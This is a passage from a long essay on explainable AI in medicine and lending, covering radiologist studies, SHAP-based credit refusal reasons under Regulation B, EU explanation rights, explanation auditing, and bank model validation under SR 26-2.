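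Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. The confidence interval for the second difference is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their detailed figures support that conclusion less strongly. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the plain answer (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief text that came with it was correct). They were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis with the list of five, accepting its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes doctors less likely to think of others.

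GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%), so some of the radiologists' gain may come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps doctors, mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses.

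### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that critics expect too much of post-hoc explanations. The critics object that these explanations only approximate how a model works and may leave doctors with a false sense of understanding. One group calls them "fool's gold". Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts often can't describe how they really reached a judgement either, yet people still rely on their explanations.

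They also argue that an inexact explanation can give doctors a functional understanding of a model, meaning the ability to predict how it will behave. They cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. A doctor who can do that can better judge how much weight to give a prediction. She can also justify her decision to a patient more fully if she combines the explanation with information about how the company designed and tested the model.

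Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can encourage overreliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. But they point out that human explanations can also encourage it, and that hospitals can reduce the risk. For example, software could make doctors wait thirty seconds or record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Mishra and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, agree that such measures reduce overreliance, although they take more effort.

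The comparison with human experts is a good answer to anyone who demands that an explanation match the model exactly, but it is a less convincing answer to Jabbour's results. A doctor can't question a heatmap, whereas if a colleague diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's collarbones, she could ask why, and the reply would probably expose the mistake.

Hatherley and colleagues also rely on Senoner's experiments for the claim that heatmaps help clinicians overrule wrong predictions. In those experiments, heatmaps helped only the factory workers do this. The radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions with heatmaps than without, so Senoner's medical evidence supports the claim about accuracy but not the one about catching errors.

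### What differs between the studies

The most important difference seems to be whether people can check the explanation against something in front of them. The factory heatmaps marked places where a circuit board differed from a faultless one. A worker could look there and see whether a component was missing, without knowing anything about the AI. This would explain why people recruited online with no factory experience gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps, almost as much as the workers' 7.7. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance on AI better than explanations did.

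A lung lesion is harder to verify because it can be faint even when someone points to it. The heatmaps of Jabbour's biased models gave clinicians evidence about the models rather than the disease, and clinicians could use it only by asking whether a model was fit for its purpose.

The studies also differ in how often and in what way the AI was wrong. Senoner's models were right on at least nine images in ten, and their few mistakes may not have shared a cause. Jabbour's biased models made systematic errors, and the same clinicians also saw a standard model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased explanations can make people trust sound ones less, which might be why heatmaps added only 1.5 points to the benefit of Jabbour's standard model.

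The type of explanation may also matter. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, explanations that show similar past cases or refer to medical concepts had better results for both decisions and opinions. Doctors can more easily compare these explanations with what they already know.

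Ud Din and colleagues call this research methodologically fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They also rejected 90 papers at the final stage of selection because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, likewise found both positive and negative effects among 53 studies of explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty.

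*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* reports that AI explanations reduced errors among members of the public reading radiology reports, whether or not the AI's recommendation was correct. The proposed reason is that the explanations prompted readers to monitor their own thinking. Such readers may reach the right answer without working out what is wrong with the AI, so the result is more encouraging for patients than for people trying to find a model's flaws.

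An auditor's job is to find errors, so whether people reject a model's wrong outputs matters more to her than their overall accuracy. A study that reports only overall accuracy can make an explanation look useful when it has just made people more likely to agree with the model. Jabbour recommends checking a model for biased behaviour before a hospital starts using it. For the model that diagnosed pneumonia from age, a validator could do this without a heatmap by comparing its predictions with confirmed diagnoses among patients over 80.

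## The reasons lenders must give for refusing credit

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require US lenders to explain why they refuse credit. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. The Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. If a lender could give any reason it liked, it could refuse an applicant because of her race and blame her income. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore argues that the law requires faithful reasons.

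The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, supports that reading. It says a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and may not leave out a principal one. The reasons must be faithful to the decision even when they seem implausible. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to name it, even if nobody can see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan.

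*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* include a checklist of 23 common reasons, but a lender can't just tick the nearest one. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

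The duty is limited in other ways. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender may also leave the reasons out of its first letter and instead tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

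### How an attribution becomes a reason

A lender with a complex model can use feature attributions to choose the reasons. With SHAP, it could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the people to compare the applicant with, who serve as the background data.
2. Calculate how much each input lowered her score relative to theirs.
3. Combine inputs that describe the same thing, such as several measures of debt.
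4. Match the largest negative amounts to standard phrases and print up to four of them.

In the loan example, SHAP attributed −0.25 to postcode and −0.15 to income, so the bank would give "area of residence" and "income" as its reasons. The applicant would not learn that a quarter of the fall in her score came from the combination of the two, or that the bank would have approved her with either an income of £45,000 or a different postcode. She would get the same letter if the attributions had been −0.39 and −0.01.

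The comparison used in step 1 can change the reasons, and Regulation B lets the lender choose it. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

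Suppose a simple scorecard adds up points for two factors, and an applicant needs 70 to pass.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| Time in job | 25 | 40 | 38 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on income and 15 on time in her job, so income is the main reason. Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is 5 points short on income and 13 on time in her job, so time in her job becomes the main reason. The second comparison is probably more useful to her because it shows what separates her from people who got credit. On a scorecard with ten factors, the choice of comparison could also change which four the lender names.

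For a scorecard like this one, the shortfalls equal the SHAP values calculated with the usual shortcut of treating the inputs as independent. The two official methods correspond to two choices of background data. SHAP therefore fits a rule that regulators wrote for scorecards, but more complex models create additional problems.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes one way to apply the idea to them. It sorts the inputs into six groups and compares a refused applicant with real applicants who passed. The amount that group $j$ contributes to her disadvantage is

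$$C_j = \sum_r \omega_r\,\phi_j(r),$$

where $\phi_j(r)$ is the group's SHAP value when the comparison is with the successful applicant $r$, and the weights $\omega_r$ add up to 1. The group with the largest total is the leading candidate for a reason. With only six groups, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model, so the lender can calculate the result exactly and need not rely on random samples.

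Even an exact calculation doesn't show that the lender compared the applicant with the right people. It also doesn't always identify which factor the lender should name. If the group of credit card factors has the largest total, the cause could be a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use. A lender that names the balance when the low limit was the cause has given the wrong reason.

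Grouping inputs can also change which reason comes first. Suppose three measures of debt get −0.08 each and income gets −0.15. Income comes first if the lender ranks the inputs separately, but debt comes first, at −0.24, if the lender adds the three debt measures together. A lender could keep a sensitive factor out of the top four reasons by splitting it into enough separately ranked inputs.

Regulation B helps lenders choose between two versions of SHAP, a choice that specialists dispute. Its commentary allows a lender to name only factors that its system scored. Conditional SHAP can attribute a refusal to postcode even when the model never uses it, and a letter giving that reason would break the rule. The shortcut of treating inputs as independent avoids this mistake.

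### Tests of the tools that lenders use

The research organisation FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test whether explanation tools can help lenders meet these requirements. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes how they applied tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools, including SHAP, to a range of credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* reports that the study judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability.

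FinRegLab (2023) reports that some tools reliably identified features that matter for regulatory purposes, even in complex models. This is good evidence that lenders can explain such models at least partly. But no tool performed best on every task, and FinRegLab (2022) urged lenders to interpret the results carefully because many features in credit models are correlated. A refusal letter based on a poor tool can also look just like one based on a good tool.

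FinRegLab also concluded that researchers can evaluate the tools without knowing the true explanation. But they still need some measure of which features matter, and such measures can give conflicting results, as AXE, PGI and PGU did for the manipulated classifiers. The companies in FinRegLab's study had a strong incentive to show what their tools could do, so the results are a better guide to what an honest lender can achieve than to what a dishonest one would report.

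Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP can also change the leading reason. A letter that lists four reasons would often be more stable than one that gives only the leading reason, because the list would change only when a feature entered or left the top four.

### The withdrawn circular and the 2026 amendments

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

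The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circular had only interpreted existing law, so the Act still requires lenders to give reasons, and neither the regulation nor the commentary exempts complex models. But the explicit warning is gone, and lenders may reasonably expect the agency to pay less attention to the issue.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB's summary of the changes, on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to the reasons lenders must give consumers for refusing credit. But the agency removed the "effects test" and said that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Under that form of liability, a lender could break the law without anyone intending to discriminate, if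 its policy disadvantaged one group without good justification.

The amendment makes a faithful letter less useful for challenging discrimination. Previously, an applicant whose letter named her postcode as a reason might have used it as the starting point for a disparate-impact claim under the Act. Under the new rule, she would need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her race, which a short list of factors will rarely provide. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the changes in federal court in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

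Under a second rule, issued in May 2026, lenders no longer have to include their reasons for refusal in the data they report about small-business loans. Outside researchers could have used those reasons to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single refusal letter, such as a lender giving different reasons to similar businesses.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, as part of their right of access to personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually demand human review, give their view and contest the result.

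The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation" of an individual decision only in a recital, which is introductory text that is not binding by itself. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's highest court would have to settle what organisations must disclose.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check (Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The Court held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand the explanation so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard.

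The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, and it has the same weakness, because a bank could truthfully mention the £45,000 and omit the effect of the applicant's postcode. The Court did not say how to choose among several true counterfactuals, although its reference to the principles "actually applied" suggests that a bank would find it hard to defend leaving out a major factor.

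The ruling also requires a company that claims its method is a trade secret to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. This could matter more than the explanation itself, because the authority or court can compare the information with what the company told the customer.

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This helps a bank that buys a model more than it helps the bank's customers. Bordt and colleagues, who analysed a draft of the Act, thought the draft required some transparency but not necessarily an explanation in the technical sense.

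Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right can apply when a bank employee made the final decision with the help of a model.

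In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many credit models may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

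The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation appears to be in force already.

The right in Article 86 depends on the use of a high-risk system, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article if they had wanted to. The applicant's reading fits the timetable better, but until a court decides, the GDPR is a safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

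### The argument against relying on a lender's explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that laws like these cannot achieve their aims through post-hoc explanations. Their argument runs as follows.

1. People want an explanation so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. It serves these purposes only if it is true.
2. A lender's interests conflict with those of an applicant it has refused.
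3. A complicated model has no single correct explanation.
4. The lender can therefore pick an explanation that suits it, by choosing the method, its settings, the background data or even the model.
5. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation does better to test the model's decisions directly.

They support the third and fourth steps with experiments. For each person in the German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations. They also trained two types of model on data about diabetes patients. The two models made the same prediction 94% of the time, but SHAP's explanations of a shared prediction could be quite different for each model. A bank with two equally accurate models can therefore deploy the one with more convenient explanations, and an examiner would struggle to show that the bank should have chosen the other.

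Another experiment compared SHAP charts for two models of breast cancer data. One model was 96% accurate. The other, trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, was only 36% accurate, but their charts were hard to tell apart. An examiner who looked only at the charts might not notice that a model had learned nothing useful.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys a black box has some discretion over how to explain it. They see no alternative to forbidding black boxes and requiring simpler models in areas where society is unwilling to allow that discretion.

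The argument is more convincing for attributions than for counterfactuals. Whether income contributed −0.15 or −0.20 to a refusal depends on how the bank defines a contribution, so facts about the model alone can't settle it. By contrast, one query can check whether the model would have approved the applicant with an income of £45,000. A bank with many true counterfactuals to choose from can still pick the least revealing, but it risks detection if it invents one.

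Regulation B also limits the lender's discretion by requiring the lender to give the principal reasons and describing how to find them. These limits are loose, as the scorecard example shows, but a court can still check the letter against them. The last step of the argument helps a regulator who has access to the model, but not the applicant, who has only the letter and cannot query the model.

### How honest explanations can make an audit cheaper

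Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) showed in *XAudit* that for some models an honest explanation can replace hundreds of queries. This challenges another assumption made by Bordt and colleagues, that explanations add little once an examiner can query the model.

The auditor wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing only that feature would change at least some decisions. She knows the model's type. For each application she submits, she receives the decision and an explanation produced by a method both sides agreed on in advance.

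Without explanations, an auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in, say, postcode, and look for a pair that gets different decisions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all possible pairs would get different decisions, her chance of finding none after $n$ pairs is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If that share is one in a hundred, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

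With honest counterfactuals and a linear model, she needs only one query. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves the application if the total is high enough. In the study, the counterfactual is the closest possible application that would have received the other decision. If $x$ is the original application, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the closest alternative $x'$ satisfies

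$$x' - x = -\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

Each input therefore changes in proportion to its weight, and an input with zero weight does not change. The auditor only has to check whether the postcode in the counterfactual differs from the one she submitted.

Suppose a bank scores applications as 3 times income plus 4 times a postcode rating, on comparable scales, and an applicant is 5 points short of approval. The closest approved application has an income 0.6 higher and a postcode rating 0.8 higher, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The auditor can tell that the model uses the postcode rating because it differs between the two applications.

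The method fails if the bank gives her a different true counterfactual. Raising income alone by 1.67 would also have led to approval, and an auditor who took this for the closest alternative would wrongly conclude that the model ignores postcode. A bank might have an honest reason to give this explanation, since an applicant can make one change more easily than two, even though it can be nearly useless to an auditor.

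Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, where the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the feature the auditor is checking for does not appear on the path, she changes the answer to one of the questions and follows another branch. The table gives the average number of queries she needed to find that a tree used sex, over 1,000 attempts.

| Dataset | Maximum depth of tree | Queries with explanations | Queries at random |
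|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult | 12 | 9 | 299 |
| Adult | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 12 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit default | 15 | 54 | 905 |

These are large savings, but the explanation in this test is part of the model. A path through a tree shows the rules the tree applied, whereas SHAP only summarises their effect. The results therefore support using readable models at least as much as explaining black boxes. Finding that a tree uses sex somewhere also does not show how many applicants this affects.

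A third type of explanation, the anchor, describes a range of inputs within which the model gives the same decision. In the worst case, the auditor learned nothing from truthful anchors beyond the decision itself. Typical anchors were more useful, and on the Adult data they cut the number of queries needed to learn a linear model by more than half.

All of these savings depend on the bank answering honestly. If it answers every query from a different model, no auditor can detect this from the answers alone, and Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party should hold the model and answer on the bank's behalf. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to check the explanations, which can take more queries than they save. By Yadav and colleagues' formula, confirming an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence,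 takes about 18,400 test cases, while the random search for an effect of the same size took about 300 pairs.

An auditor can easily check that the model approves the bank's counterfactual application, but it is much harder to check that the model would approve no application closer to the original. She can test random applications closer to the original than the bank's counterfactual, and if the model approves one, the bank did not report the closest. For some types of model, a complete check could take an impractical amount of computation.

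Yadav and colleagues recommend ignoring anchors and testing at random when the lender is likely to lie. This is close to the advice from Bordt and colleagues, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Explanations can save an auditor a great deal of work if something other than the lender's goodwill ensures that they are truthful, such as a method fixed in advance and run by a third party.

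### Reasons that help applicants correct their data

Testing a model's decisions does not reveal when a lender has the wrong information about an applicant. The applicant can tell that she never missed a payment, but an auditor who submits an application with a missed payment learns only how the model treats missed payments.

Under US law, a lender that refuses an applicant because of overdue debts has to name them as the reason, which she can check against what she knows. Under the CFPB's commentary, it is not enough to tell her that the lender used a credit report, or to list the main factors behind her credit score. If the lender used a report, she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors with the agency that compiled it. She may find that the debt belongs to someone with the same name, have it removed and apply again. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine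 Learning* describes refusal notices as part of a wider system for dealing with decisions based on inaccurate data.

The overdue debt only has to be a factor that lowered her score and that she can check. It doesn't have to be the only reason for the refusal, or even the most important one, so the objection that a model has no single correct explanation matters little here. The lender also has less reason to mislead her than when she suspects discrimination, since correcting the mistake may gain it a reliable customer.

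The letter may still be too vague to reveal the error. The bank might have recorded her income as £3,000 when it was £30,000. Regulation B allows the bank to give "income" as the reason without stating the figure it used, so she might assume she earned too little and give up. In the EU she could use her right of access to obtain the data, and the missing zero would be easy to spot.

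## Developers and banks preparing explanations for an auditor

Laws and company policies can require clear explanations, but software developers and data scientists usually have to produce them. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a written policy improves those explanations. In the first experiment, 124 graduate students designed explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

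The device uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would operate it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each student wrote a general account of the device, as a handbook might, and explanations of individual diagnoses. The researchers planned about eight hours for the task. They recruited from a course where 63% of students had internship, research or work experience in data science and all had taken classes on explanation tools such as LIME.

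The researchers randomly assigned the students to six versions of a policy. The short versions were one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. That sentence asks for plain-language documentation, notice that the system is in use, the name of whoever is responsible, and clear explanations of outcomes. The long versions added a list of specific requirements, such as evidence of accuracy, the device's limitations and a way to report harm. At each length, one version said the policy's purpose was to help people and AI work together, one said it was to preserve patients' dignity, and one gave no purpose.

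These students only had to assess their own compliance. In a second experiment the next semester, 70 students received a long policy and knew that their grade depended on following it.

The researchers scored the work on nine of the policy's requirements. They separately checked for four faults that make an explanation useless to its readers: it makes no sense even to experts, it requires knowledge of machine learning, it requires medical knowledge that patients lack, or it does not account for how nurses and patients would use the device.

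The wording of the policy made little difference to what students reported. They tended to include the model's accuracy whether or not their version required it, and they rarely named the responsible organisation, even though this request was in the first sentence of every version. Nearly all the explanations of individual diagnoses (98%) marked parts of the photograph, often without explaining what the marks meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

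Students also overrated their work, often claiming to have met requirements they plainly had not. *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), a short companion report, reports that 58% of students given a short policy claimed their explanation was effective for its purpose, compared with 28% of those given a long one. Only the long policy called for evidence of effectiveness.

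Grading raised compliance with almost every requirement, but the quality of the explanations barely changed. In the first experiment, 88% of the individual explanations required knowledge of machine learning to understand, compared with 86% in the second. Even when graded, only 20% of students stated which personal data the device had used.

Nahar and colleagues think the students failed mainly because they did not realize how much patients' needs differed from their own. The policy described the required result but not how to achieve it, for example by interviewing patients, so students used the tools they already knew. In their written reflections, they complained about having to use plain language and rarely wondered what a patient would want to know. A few students did well with the same training. One told the patient the diagnosis and what it could lead to, and ended with "Please seek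 urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist."

No nurse or patient judged the explanations, and a company would probably have had designers and medical staff to help. We can also learn little from the students' choice of tools, since their course had taught those tools. The evidence for the effect of grading is stronger, even though the two groups took the course in different semesters. Compliance failed to rise on only a few requirements, and one of these was naming the responsible organisation, which the researchers had dropped from the second policy.

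### Michael Power's theory of auditing

The graded students improved most on what a grader could easily check. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a similar pattern in public life long before SHAP existed. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he argues that political demands for accountability led organisations to formalise their work so that others could audit it. He thinks audits promise more than they can deliver and often harm the audited organisation by imposing their own values on it. According to the London School of Economics, where he is a professor, he found that organisations were introducing numerical measures of performance to become "auditable".

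An inspector can read a school's records in an afternoon but cannot sit in every classroom for a year, so the school has a reason to improve its records first. In CaMP Anthropology's *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), two anthropologists recall how British universities, schools and charities had to create paper trails and minutes for outside inspectors. They felt the measures were drawing them away from teaching, research and the care of students.

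The reading level of the retinopathy explanations shows how a number can come apart from the quality it is supposed to measure. The long policy required text for untrained users to be at an eighth-grade level, suitable for readers of about 13. The researchers checked this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which gives the school grade as

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

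The successful student's summary for the patient has three sentences, 41 words and 74 syllables, which gives it a score of about 11. On its own, it would fail. "The red part of the picture made the score go up" scores below 2, so a grader who relied on the formula would prefer it, even though it gives a patient no useful information.

Power's theory, applied to AI, predicts that audits will favour explanations that produce a number or chart for every decision, cost little, work on any model and can be kept on file. SHAP and LIME have all of these features, though SHAP costs little only if the firm estimates its values by sampling rather than calculating them exactly. Asking applicants whether they understood a refusal letter is slower, and the answers are harder to compare from one year to the next.

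Power later tried to explain why auditing keeps growing although so many people criticise it. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that producing an audit trail forms habits, so people who have learned to make auditable records keep making them. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this as an answer to critics of the original theory. If this is right, bank staff who have filed a SHAP chart with every model for five years may keep doing so even if nobody reads the charts.

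### Which explanations firms use, and for whom

Much of the evidence on firms' habits fits the prediction. Nearly two thirds of the AI-using financial firms in the Bank of England's survey used SHAP. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) describes post-hoc tools that work on any model as standard wherever banks use complex models. The researchers interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, and saw a system without them as a liability however transparent it was.

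Still, how easily these professionals could follow a system's reasons affected whether they trusted it, used it and felt able to defend it. This suggests that explanations were not just a formality, although defending a decision to a supervisor partly depends on having something to put on file.

People who work with explanation tools seem to have a low opinion of them. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who apply such tools to models that process text. About 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they used, and practitioners found it hard to tell whether an explanation was any good. A firm that uses a tool its own experts distrust may be doing so to satisfy an auditor, or because it has nothing better.

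SHAP's popularity is weak evidence for Power's theory, because a free tool that works on any model would be popular even without auditors. In the firms that Bhatt and colleagues studied, the main users of explanations were developers who wanted to debug their models. The retinopathy students used much the same tools whether or not anyone graded their compliance. Audits probably influence what firms write down more than which tools they install.

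Records made for an auditor also differ from what a firm's own staff need. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that blocks suspicious payments. Compliance officers and regulators need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, so they can reconstruct any decision later. Fraud analysts want to know which features raised the alarm, so they can quickly decide whether to override it.

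A SHAP chart made for one of these groups may not be much use to another. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations should provide under the GDPR, experts called a SHAP plot "uninformative" and "too difficult for me", and two thought such explanations might mislead. One expert said customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The rules give firms little help. The eight experts whom Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed for *From Regulation to Interaction* found the EU AI Act's requirements for explanations vague.

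A bank can also have one explanation on file while its customers hear another. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports on a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system made the loan decisions, and loan officers had to justify them but could not overrule them. The system gave a few bullet points for each refusal, but these could be baffling, such as "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

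Many officers hid their confusion and gave customers reasons that sounded professional, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when the system had not used them. Customers often left confused, and some moved to another bank. An auditor who read only the system's bullet points would not have known about any of this.

### How US banks validate models

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to have their models checked by people other than the developers. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how in April 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the full text of SR 26-2.

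Like its predecessor, SR 26-2 relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. Without that influence, a validator could correctly report that a credit model relies on postcode, and the lending department could ignore her.

The guidance divides validation into three parts. For a credit model, they could work as follows.

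1. **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the design, the data and the assumptions. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the agencies mention "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as more practical options. She might use SHAP to look for an input with a suspiciously large effect, or build a simple scorecard and study the applicants on whom the two models disagree.
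2. **Outcomes analysis.** She compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 4% risk of default and 9% defaulted, something is wrong, whatever the charts show.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank repeats such checks as its customers and the economy change.

SR 26-2 therefore treats explanations as one option within one part of validation. They have a particular use in lending, because outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with repayments, covers only people who got a loan. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so this analysis can't reveal that it wrongly refused them. A feature attribution can at least suggest why the bank refused an applicant, although attributions are unreliable when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in credit data.

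Writers on bank models sometimes expect more from explanations than this. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) recommends SHAP, LIME and similar tools so that banks can understand their complex models and describe them to regulators, but warns that the tools are approximations. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, advises institutions to treat SHAP outputs as consistent with the "outcome analysis" requirement of SR 11-7.

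That is a mistake, because a SHAP value contains no information about what happened after the prediction. A model could be wrong about every borrower and still have a SHAP chart for each of them. The paper also recommends permutation importance, which does use real outcomes because it measures how much accuracy the model loses when an input is shuffled. But a bank that adopted only SHAP would have the kind of file Power's theory predicts, with a document under every heading and no test of whether the model's predictions came true.

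Under SR 26-2, a bank's internal audit department generally assesses whether the bank's validation practices are rigorous, rather than repeating the validation. It has to judge the validator's work largely from what she recorded, which makes the file more important.

The agencies also reduced the pressure on banks to comply. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

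Less pressure could mean less paperwork, less testing or both. A bank has a reason to check whether borrowers default more often than predicted, because it loses money if they do. It has much less reason to check whether it refuses good applicants from certain postcodes, because the only loss it would notice is the business they would have brought. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Voluntary validation is therefore likely to protect the bank better than the people it refuses.

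SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to decide on suitable controls. As of April, they planned to request information on how banks use them. Evite and colleagues report that institutions are trying out language models that turn SHAP values into sentences for customer-facing and compliance staff. The guidance then covers the credit model but not the language model that explains it.

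### Loan decisions by people who could avoid an explanation

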